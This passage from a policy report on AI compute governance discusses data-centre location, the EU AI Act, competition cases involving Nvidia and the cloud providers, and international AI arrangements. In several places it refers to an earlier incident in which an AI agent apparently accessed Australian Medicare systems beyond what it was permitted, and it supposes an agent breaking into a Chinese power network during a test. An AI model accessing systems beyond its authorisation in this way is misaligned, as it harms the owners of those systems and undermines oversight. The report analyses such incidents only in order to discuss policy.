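Whether 1.8 percent would make a company go elsewhere depends on how good the alternatives are. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top the ranking, but a one-year delay drops the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. India's disadvantage relative to the United States must therefore be smaller than the 5.4 percent that such a delay costs. With gaps this small, even a three-month review might occasionally decide where a data centre goes.

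A safety review need not add three months, though. An American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and a regulator could do much of its work during construction and while the owner waits for a grid connection. A government could also speed up other steps for companies that accept its safety conditions, much as Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast approval for projects that use clean energy or invest in the grid. Even if the review did add three months, a country that shortened its grid queue by the same amount would be no less attractive than before.

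Finland is near the top of the ranking and Germany is last, although the AI Act applies in both, so the Act's costs can't explain much of the gap between them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute most of the difference between countries to how fast projects get permits and power.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model where companies put data centres. Their model does not measure how firms respond to AI safety law, and it leaves out AI model testing, incident reporting and fines. Its figures are also less exact than they look. A six-month delay costs $353 million, but the next six months add only $190 million. They base the model mostly on public data, call its conclusions tentative and trust its trends more than any one number.

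Moving a data centre abroad doesn't always help a company avoid regulation. If a law applies to everyone who sells a model in France, a developer can't escape it by training the model in Abu Dhabi. It would have to stop selling the model in France. Relocation is a greater threat to rules on the computing itself, such as a duty to notify the authorities before a large training run, because those rules may stop applying once the computers are in another country.

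Companies sometimes withhold products from a market because of its regulations. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The dispute was mostly about training on Europeans' personal data, so it is weak evidence about the burden of safety rules. But it suggests that even a market of about 450 million people cannot count on getting every product, and a smaller country would have more reason to worry about losing access.

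### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's power to regulate beyond its borders the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she argues that it depends partly on what a rule targets, because investors can move their money abroad to escape regulation but consumers rarely move. She adds that a rule spreads when a company finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

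The AI Act mostly regulates access to European customers. It applies to anyone who places an AI model or system on the EU market, wherever they and their computers are. It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI systems if people in the EU use the output. A recruitment firm in Singapore that ranks job applicants for a Dutch employer therefore cannot avoid the Act by running the software at home. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

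The strictest duties for these models depend on training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's revoked order, and Belfield estimates that GPT-4 exceeded it in 2023. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can extend these duties to models trained with less compute that it considers equally capable.

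The Commission can fine a developer that breaches these duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine is much easier to collect from a company with European customers and offices. If a company has neither, the EU would be in much the same position as Australia.

EU governments gave final approval to the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 29 June 2026. The omnibus mainly postpones the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in recruitment, education and law enforcement. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that the omnibus does not suspend the Act, and HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* reports that the duties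 for general-purpose models did not change.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released from August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable labels for AI-made content, older systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
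| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems released from 2 August 2026 had to meet the labelling rule immediately, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) points out. But if a recruitment program treats a European job applicant unfairly, the applicant cannot rely on the EU AI Act's high-risk rules until December 2027.

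The omnibus also clarifies that the Commission's AI Office oversees systems a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities still supervise areas such as law enforcement, border management and finance, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. This gives the EU one supervisor for the companies that are hardest for a single member state to handle.

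### Harm outside the EU

The AI Act applies to foreign companies because they do business in Europe, but it does not necessarily protect people outside Europe whom those companies harm. Suppose the agent in the Medicare breach ran on a model that OpenAI also sold in the EU. OpenAI would then have duties under the Act for that model, but those duties might not cover the agent, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. However, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat later development by the same company as part of the same life cycle, so the duties could cover an internal version of a model already on sale. If OpenAI had never sold the model in Europe, the exemption would be much more likely to apply.

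Even if the duties applied, they might not cover the harm. The Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, and developers must reduce such risks "at Union level". Its list of serious incidents includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It does not explicitly require a death to happen in Europe. But reading some program files and creating a small test file, as in Australia, would be very unlikely to count as a serious incident anywhere.

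If the agent had instead shut down Australian hospitals and patients had died, OpenAI might have had to report the incident to the AI Office and perhaps to authorities in member states. The Act does not require developers to inform the Australian government or give Australian patients a right to compensation. The Commission could fine a company for neglecting its duties, but it would decide for itself whether to pursue a case with no European victims.

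People outside the EU can still benefit from its rules if a company changes its product everywhere. If a developer trains a model to refuse to break into computer networks, and sells the same model worldwide, the refusal protects a clinic in Argentina as well as one in Spain. But a developer can require identity checks for European customers alone, which does nothing to stop attackers elsewhere. The EU's rules are therefore most likely to protect people elsewhere when they change the model itself, and even then only if the developer does not make a separate version for Europe.

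The limits of the EU's AI Act are clearest for exports. The Act bans the sale, supply and use in the EU of certain systems, including some that score people on their social behaviour. A French company could still build such a system for a government outside the EU, as long as nobody used the system or its output in the EU. The EU could ban the export as well, but that government could then order a similar system from a company in a country without such a ban.

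## Can competition law limit concentration across borders?

The AI Act regulates what companies sell in Europe, regardless of how much of the world's compute they own. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) addresses ownership more directly, but it doesn't forbid a company to be large. A company that wins 80 percent of a market with a better product has usually done nothing illegal. It breaks the law if it uses its position to shut out rivals, and authorities can block it from buying rivals to reach that position. More than 130 jurisdictions have competition laws, and many apply them to foreign companies whose conduct affects their markets.

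### What a competition authority can do

Merger control lets an authority review a purchase before it is complete and clear it, attach conditions or block it. Companies generally have to notify the authority of a deal if their sales in the country exceed a set amount. The hyperscalers, however, got most of their compute by building data centres and ordering chips, which requires no merger approval.

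Rules against abuse of dominance apply to what a powerful company does with its position. A competition authority has to define the market, show that the company dominates it and prove that the conduct harms competition. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for rebates to computer makers that bought nearly all their processors from it. Intel appealed, and it took until 2024 for the EU's highest court to confirm that the Commission had failed to prove its case on the rebates.

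In a market study, an authority gathers evidence on how a market works, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and recommends changes that it may or may not have the power to order. The telecoms regulator Ofcom began studying British cloud services in October 2022 and a year later referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which published its final decision in July 2025, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*. The amount of AI compute added each quarter has recently doubled every nine months. If it also grew at that rate between the start of Ofcom's study and the CMA's decision, it increased about 13-fold.

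Partly because cases take so long, the EU and Britain have passed laws that set duties for the biggest digital companies in advance, without proof of abuse. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) calls these companies gatekeepers. In Britain, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for it.

### How power in one layer spreads to the next

Nvidia makes both GPUs and the networking equipment that connects them. If it delivered scarce GPUs sooner to customers who also took its network switches, a rival could lose the sale even if its switches were better. Selling one product on condition that the customer takes another is called tying, and softer versions such as bundle discounts can have the same effect. Customers may also gain from a bundle, because chips and networks designed together can run faster, so authorities usually look at the effects in each case.

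A company can also refuse to supply a competitor. Such refusals are hard to challenge because courts in Europe, and even more so in the United States, hesitate to make a company share what it has built. Supplying a competitor on worse terms can be almost as effective. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes how Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. A firm that depends on this software may find Azure cheaper even if Amazon's computers cost less to rent.

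Partnerships raise a different difficulty because the smaller company usually wants them. A staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) examined the deals that tie Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet to OpenAI and Anthropic. Typically, the cloud company invests and the developer commits to spending much of the money on that company's cloud. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, give the investor sensitive information about them, and leave other developers with less access to chips and engineers. But the developer also gets compute that it could hardly have paid for alone, and Amazon's investment has not stopped Anthropic from ordering Google's chips and renting xAI's data centre.

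Cloud companies have also long charged customers an egress fee for moving data out. At five cents per gigabyte, for example, moving a petabyte (one million gigabytes) would cost $50,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI but not for a university laboratory. Even without the fee, a customer may have to rewrite programs that rely on features only its current cloud offers.

### Arm, Mellanox and Inflection

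In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy the British chip designer Arm from the Japanese investor SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses its designs to companies across the industry, including Nvidia's competitors. Several authorities feared that Nvidia would hold back new designs from these rivals or learn their plans through the licensing work. Britain and the EU opened in-depth investigations in 2021, the FTC sued to block the purchase that December, and China had not approved it. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022. The case suggests that authorities in several jurisdictions can together stop a purchase, but it is weaker evidence that they were right to do so, because no court tested their fears.

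Nvidia had more success with Mellanox, an Israeli networking company it agreed to buy in 2019 for about $7 billion. The European Commission considered whether Nvidia could use its GPUs to push Mellanox's products, or the reverse. It thought this unlikely and cleared the deal in December 2019 without conditions. China's market regulator cleared it four months later with seven conditions, two of them secret. The five public ones concern bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and information protection, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026).

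Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*, reports that China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and keep its products compatible with rival hardware. The Chinese regulator had reason to take the deal seriously, because Mellanox's technology lets thousands of processors work together and is now central to Nvidia's data-centre business. But US export controls later barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips to China. In September 2025 the regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had breached both the conditions and Chinese competition law. Nvidia says the findings concern its compliance with the export controls. If so, it may be unable to satisfy both governments. Since April 2026 Nvidia has been able to ask China to lift the conditions, but they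 remain in force until the regulator agrees.

The secret conditions may have had little to do with competition. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two US House committees on 2 December 2026 that the company had accepted undisclosed terms, according to The News International's *Nvidia made confidential concessions to Chinese regulators over key technology, lawyer says* (2026). John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said that Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology out of the United States. As Stan notes, Moolenaar did not name the technology or say whether the commitment still applies, and Reuters could not establish whether it was one of the two secret conditions.

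In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, without buying the company. It reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to Inflection's models. That September the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that taking over the team and its know-how amounted to a merger it could review, then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

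Germany's Federal Cartel Office agreed in November that hiring a team in this way can count as a merger. But it could not review the deal because German law required the start-up to have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection had none. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to examine the deal. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

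These cases suggest that parallel review is most effective against a purchase that a company cannot carry out country by country. Nvidia could not own Arm everywhere except Britain, so an objection from one large market might have been enough to stop the deal. Conditions attached to an approval can have a narrower reach, since a Brazilian customer cannot rely on the terms that China obtained for Chinese customers. Local thresholds may also let some purchases escape review abroad, because a start-up with talented engineers but few users may have no substantial operations outside its home country.

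### Cloud and chip investigations at the end of 2026

On 8 December 2026 the EU brought cloud services under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for the first time. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) names Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. It does not include Google's cloud, the third largest.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains that cloud companies had not been covered because they mostly sell to organisations, which makes individual users hard to count. The European Commission therefore opened a special investigation in November 2025 and relied on other evidence, such as the size of AWS and Azure, their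 long lead and the proprietary features that make it hard for customers to switch. The Commission argues that heavy investment in AI is strengthening their position.

AWS and Azure have six months to comply with the DMA. They must let users transfer their data continuously and must not hinder them from switching between software offered on their clouds. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply. But Kirkwood points out that few of the DMA's other duties were written for cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating how well the law suits them. The DMA does not cover chip sales, including Nvidia's. The EU's Data Act bans charges for switching cloud provider from January 2027, but GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) cautions that moving an application remains "the hard part".

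Britain has treated the same two companies more gently. The CMA's investigation found that both had significant market power and recommended that its board consider strategic market status for their cloud services. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, describes how the board declined in March 2026 to prioritise that step and pointed to changes the companies were making voluntarily. They promised to drop egress fees for British customers who leave, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to competitors'.

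By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their fees for leaving and built their first connections, to Google. Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now wants customers to be able to manage logins across clouds more easily and move systems without extra hurdles. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027, and a full investigation remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The CMA is also collecting evidence from cloud developers on these technical obstacles, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

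The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group, objects that large technology companies' voluntary promises tend to be vague and hard to enforce, and says three and a half years have been lost since Ofcom began its study. However, the CMA's approach produced some changes within about six months, though it is still unclear whether more customers will switch as a result. The CMA found no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, so it has proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which would give the CMA power over those prices.

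| Authority | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AWS and Azure | Gatekeepers since 8 December 2026, with six months to comply |
| CMA, Britain | AWS and Microsoft cloud services | Voluntary commitments, next update in spring 2027 |
| CMA, Britain | Microsoft's business software | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 |
| French competition authority | Nvidia | Investigation almost complete in July 2026 |
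| US Department of Justice | Nvidia's practices and its purchase of Hugging Face | Both under review in October 2026 |
| China's market regulator | Nvidia and the Mellanox conditions | Preliminary finding of a breach, final ruling pending |

The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) is the source for the deadline in the software case, and *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) is the source for the French case. The US Justice Department is examining how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could affect competition in AI, while its older investigation covers Nvidia's broader practices (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models, including many that compete with those of Nvidia's biggest customers.

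### The economic defence of concentration

Large companies can often supply compute more cheaply. They negotiate better prices for chips and electricity, and because their customers' busy hours differ, fewer machines stand idle. They can also afford projects that small companies cannot. Designing an AI chip costs a great deal before the first one works, and Google could justify the expense because it needed so many chips. Its TPUs are now one of the main alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. A rule that had kept Google small might have left Nvidia with less competition.

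Meyers and Bourreau (2025) argue in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* that market shares are a poor guide to competition in an industry that changes this fast. They put more weight on investment, frequent breakthroughs and new companies' ability to raise money. A developer can now build on an open-weight model instead of paying to train its own. Smaller cloud companies may also win business as more compute goes to running and adapting models, since this work does not always need the largest data centres. They find that the hyperscalers have so far, on balance, helped competition among developers by supplying money and compute. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators gave support or input to their project at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, but none of them is responsible for the findings.

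The argument is stronger for models than for data centres. Meyers and Bourreau concede that the hyperscalers seem to win an even larger share of AI developers' business than of ordinary cloud business. According to ITPro's *'Misses the mark'*, the CMA found that the capital required for data centres, networks and servers creates substantial barriers to entering the cloud market. Amazon and Microsoft criticised the CMA's report. CoreWeave and xAI show that newcomers can enter, but each needed billions of dollars and a large supply of Nvidia chips to reach even a few percent of the world's compute.

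Meyers and Bourreau recommend narrow measures against well-documented problems. They acknowledge the risk of waiting, since some authorities believe they acted too late in older digital markets, after one or two companies had won. An authority can repeal an unnecessary rule on data transfers within months, but undoing a merger after ten years of joint engineering may be close to impossible. This difference favours light, reversible rules early on and close review of large purchases.

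### How authorities work together

Competition authorities already consult one another often. In the Arm case, FTC staff worked with their counterparts in the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Merging companies want compatible decisions, so they often sign waivers that let authorities exchange confidential documents. Companies under investigation for abuse have less reason to sign, and without a waiver or a special agreement, secrecy laws often prevent the exchange. *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (Kitson, 2026) describes the European Commission's cloud case as a joint investigation with the Dutch competition authority, but both authorities work under the same EU law.

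In July 2024 the European Commission, the CMA, the FTC and the US Department of Justice issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They agreed on the main risks, including control of scarce inputs such as chips, and agreed to share what they learned, but stressed that each would decide independently. Most of the world's competition authorities also belong to the International Competition Network, which publishes recommended practices but can't order a member to open a case.

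A competition authority can ask a foreign counterpart to act against anticompetitive conduct in the counterpart's territory, a practice called positive comity. In 1997 the US Justice Department asked the European Commission to examine whether European airlines were favouring their own reservation system, Amadeus, over its American competitor Sabre. Such formal requests have been very rare, and the receiving authority can decline them. Foreign customers cannot easily sue in American courts, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Empagran* (2004) that US antitrust law generally does not cover harm that buyers suffer abroad independently of any effect in the United States.

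Sometimes one authority's work helps another country without any formal cooperation. When the CMA sets priorities, it considers whether action abroad would solve a problem in Britain. AWS and Microsoft have agreed to extend to Britain some steps they expect to take in the EU, but Britain has no right to the same treatment and relies on the companies' consent.

Small countries have less to bargain with. Some pool their resources. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, whose 21 members include Kenya, has one authority for mergers that affect several of them. OECD staff suggest that authorities consider coordinating their market studies too. They also suggest looking more closely at chips and other inputs, since most studies so far have dealt with cloud services and models. A shared study would spare a small authority much of the cost of gathering evidence, but the authority would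 still have to enforce its own decision.

### Two attempts at world competition rules

Telephone monopolies once held a position similar to that of hyperscalers today. In the 1990s many countries opened their telephone markets to foreign competitors, but a newcomer's service was useless unless its customers could call people on the old monopoly's network. The monopoly could keep newcomers out by refusing to connect them or by charging too much for the connection.

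Governments dealt with this in the telecommunications Reference Paper, a short set of rules that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiated in 1996. More than 80 members have since accepted all or part of it as a binding commitment. It applies to a "major supplier", meaning a company that can materially affect prices or supply through its control of essential facilities or its market position. Governments must stop such a company from subsidising one business with profits from another to harm competitors, misusing information it gets from them, or withholding technical details they need. They must also ensure that it connects other networks to its own promptly, without discrimination and at prices based on cost. The telecoms regulator must be independent of every supplier.

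The United States used these rules against Mexico in 2000, complaining that Telmex, Mexico's largest telephone company, was charging American carriers too much to complete calls from the United States. In 2004 a WTO panel found that the charges were well above cost and that Mexico had failed to prevent anti-competitive practices, some of which its own regulations required. Mexico did not appeal, and agreed to change its rules. The case took nearly four years, and only a government could bring it.

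The Reference Paper covers basic telecommunications, but its duties would apply fairly well to cloud computing. A major supplier of compute would have to connect its cloud to others, publish the technical details that customers need to switch providers, and treat competing developers fairly. Deciding which companies count as major suppliers would be harder, because a customer who dislikes AWS can rent similar machines from Azure or Google, whereas Telmex's network reached homes that no other network did.

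The politics would also be different. The Reference Paper required governments to restrain their own national champions for the benefit of foreign newcomers. Outside the United States and China, the dominant cloud companies are mostly foreign, so governments already have reason to restrain them, but many lack the power to do so. A compute version would therefore add most if the United States accepted it and restrained American companies on behalf of foreign customers.

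Efforts to reach a general agreement on competition at the WTO failed. Members set up a working group in 1996, with the EU as the main advocate of binding rules. By 2001 the proposal covered only basic principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, action against price-fixing cartels, voluntary cooperation, and help for countries with weak competition authorities. Even so, many developing countries feared that they would have to treat foreign giants and small local firms alike and pay for new institutions they did not need. American officials worried that negotiators would settle on weak standards and that trade disputes would interfere with antitrust cases. Talks at the ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed in 2003, and members dropped competition from the negotiating round the next year.

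The plan they rejected would have contained little about dominant companies and left merger decisions to each country. The Reference Paper imposed stricter duties but succeeded, probably because it covered only one industry, solved an obvious technical problem and was part of a bargain in which each side gained access to the other's markets.

### Treating compute like a utility

Some legal scholars would go beyond case-by-case enforcement and borrow from the law on railways, telephone networks and electricity. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose remedies that include structural separation and neutrality duties.

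Structural separation bars the owner of infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it. In 1984, after an antitrust case, the American telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks, so that their new owners would have no reason to favour AT&T's long-distance service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent compute to developers and build their own models. Under a strict separation rule, each would have to choose one business or split in two. Google would also lose the savings it gets from designing chips and models together.

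A neutrality duty requires a company to treat outside customers as well as it treats itself, without breaking the company up. If Google's own researchers and Anthropic each wanted 50,000 TPUs and only 60,000 were free, Google could not simply serve its researchers first. To check compliance, a regulator would need to see Google's internal allocations. It would also have to decide what equal treatment means when one customer signed its contract a year earlier. Telecoms regulators have long dealt with similar questions about network capacity, but their networks changed much more slowly than AI chips do.

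Authorities find it much easier to block a purchase than to break up a company, even in the company's home country. In 2025 an American judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, despite having found that the company illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The EU can order a gatekeeper that repeatedly breaks the DMA to sell part of its business, but has never done so. A country with a small market could hardly make Amazon split up, though it could require the company to treat local customers fairly as a condition of doing business there.

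Breaking up companies would also reduce their power more than their governments' power. Splitting each of the five hyperscalers into two equal companies would reduce the concentration index for owners of compute from about 1,300 to about 700. If all ten companies stayed American, the index for countries would remain above 5,000. The clinic in Nairobi would have more suppliers to choose from, but a single order from the US government could still cut it off from all ten.

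## Which cross-border rules already exist?

Governments have joined many international arrangements on AI since 2023, but most call only for discussion, reporting or cooperation. The United States alone sets the strictest cross-border rules on compute. It uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips, including chips made in Taiwan.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Binding? | Subject | After a breach |
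|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | No | Use of AI and access to it | No duties to breach |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | No | Evidence about AI | No duties to breach |
| G7 code of conduct | G7 governments and companies that volunteer | No | Development and use | Damage to reputation |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Mostly European states, with others such as Canada and Japan | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force | Use | Negotiation between states |
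| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | About 80 states | Yes | Computer crime, with or without AI | Negotiation, or a tribunal if both states agree |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China | Founding agreement only | Cooperation and access | No penalty announced |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | No, a political promise | Serious AI incidents | No agreed consequence |
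| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | No | Supply chains for infrastructure | No penalty |
| US export controls on chips | One state, with effects on buyers and sellers worldwide | Yes | Infrastructure | Fines, prison, loss of American technology |

### The United Nations and the G7

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog. The delegates discussed four broad themes but did not negotiate rules. One theme includes helping developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Such help comes close to redistributing access to compute, but the governments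 agreed only to discuss it and have no obligation to supply chips.

The second meeting will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. They would not be binding either, but they could become the agenda for a later treaty. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after New York.

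The General Assembly also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the panel's main finding on compute, which is that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. These shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, so the same caution about incomplete data probably applies.

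The panel also links the divide between countries to their ability to influence how AI develops, which depends on infrastructure and skilled people as well as access to finished products. A country whose citizens all use a foreign chatbot would still be disadvantaged by that divide. The panel's chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence, so it makes none. It can document concentration but will not propose a limit on it.

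The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Developers who follow it are expected to assess risks before and after release, protect their models against theft and report publicly on what their models can do. Companies can describe how they follow the code in a common format that the OECD manages. Ministers updated this format in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted a month later in Évian, France. A company that stops reporting may face awkward questions, but no authority can fine it under the code.

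The leaders adopted a non-binding declaration on protecting children online, which covers age-appropriate AI systems and action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They discussed AI infrastructure over lunch with executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several of these companies own or rent a large part of that infrastructure.

### Two conventions from the Council of Europe

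The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States (under Biden) have signed it. Signing creates few duties by itself. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have ratified it.

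Parties to the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights when used by public authorities or by companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's duties directly or deal with the risks another way. People whose rights a system seriously affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to challenge the system's decisions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

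If a public agency's model unfairly denied people benefits, those people would complain under their own country's law. The convention creates no international court to hear their complaints and no fine for a state that ignores them. Governments report to one another within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they settle disputes by negotiation. None of the convention's duties concerns who owns chips or data centres.

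The Council's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) does more about the attacks on Argentine health care providers, although it was not written for AI. Its parties, which include Argentina, Australia and the United States, must make unauthorised access to computers a crime, preserve electronic evidence at one another's request and help with investigations. An Argentine prosecutor could therefore ask the American authorities to have Anthropic preserve the attackers' records. The convention is less useful for accidents because it requires states to punish only intentional access. The Medicare breach would therefore raise the same problem of intent as it does in Australian law.

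### A channel for AI incidents

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. Officials met in September during a round of trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under that process (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents.

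The summit between the United States and China ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The two governments' promises appear in a White House fact sheet and a Chinese statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' names for the talks. The White House calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls them an AI dialogue.

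The US-China incident channel is supposed to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident with its country's AI models. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt message could persuade them otherwise. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that neither government had made public who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

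The warning also depends on the government knowing about the incident. OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agent had done in Australia, and a hotline between governments would not have made the company look sooner. The channel is also closed to third countries, so Australia would have to rely on OpenAI or on separate arrangements with the United States.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a fuller arrangement modelled on the two countries' Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. They argue that such talks can survive bad relations if meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. Notification is the only one of these four functions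 that the September promise clearly covers, and the procedures for it have not yet been set.

The dialogue's next session was due by the end of November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, though China's public summary did not list these subjects. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced results from such a session.

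Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safety limits, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) gives reason for doubt. It describes contrasting approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi wanting AI to stay under human control. Without a published text, the "guardrails" are at most a shared intention.

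The two leaders also planned to meet at the G20 summit near Miami on 14–15 December. The summit was unlikely to produce AI rules because the United States, the host, had already asked the group not to govern the technology. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue with China but says it must not "drift toward global governance".

### Groups led by China and the United States

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation rather than a regulator. At the conference, China's planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation, which covers eight areas, including "intelligent computing". The plan could lead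 to shared data centres or cheap access to Chinese ones, but it doesn't entitle any member to a particular amount of compute.

The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which it founded in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths (metals with many uses in electronics). Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Their declaration is non-binding. The US State Department is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million, partly for a system that would record where chips and minerals come from and speed verified shipments through customs. A pilot is due to begin in Panama's ports.

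Pax Silica deals with infrastructure more directly than the UN, the G7 or either convention. However, it aims to protect its members' supply, and a secure supply chain can still depend on one lithography company and one leading chip manufacturer. The group would reduce concentration only if its members also paid for alternatives.

### How the United States controls chips

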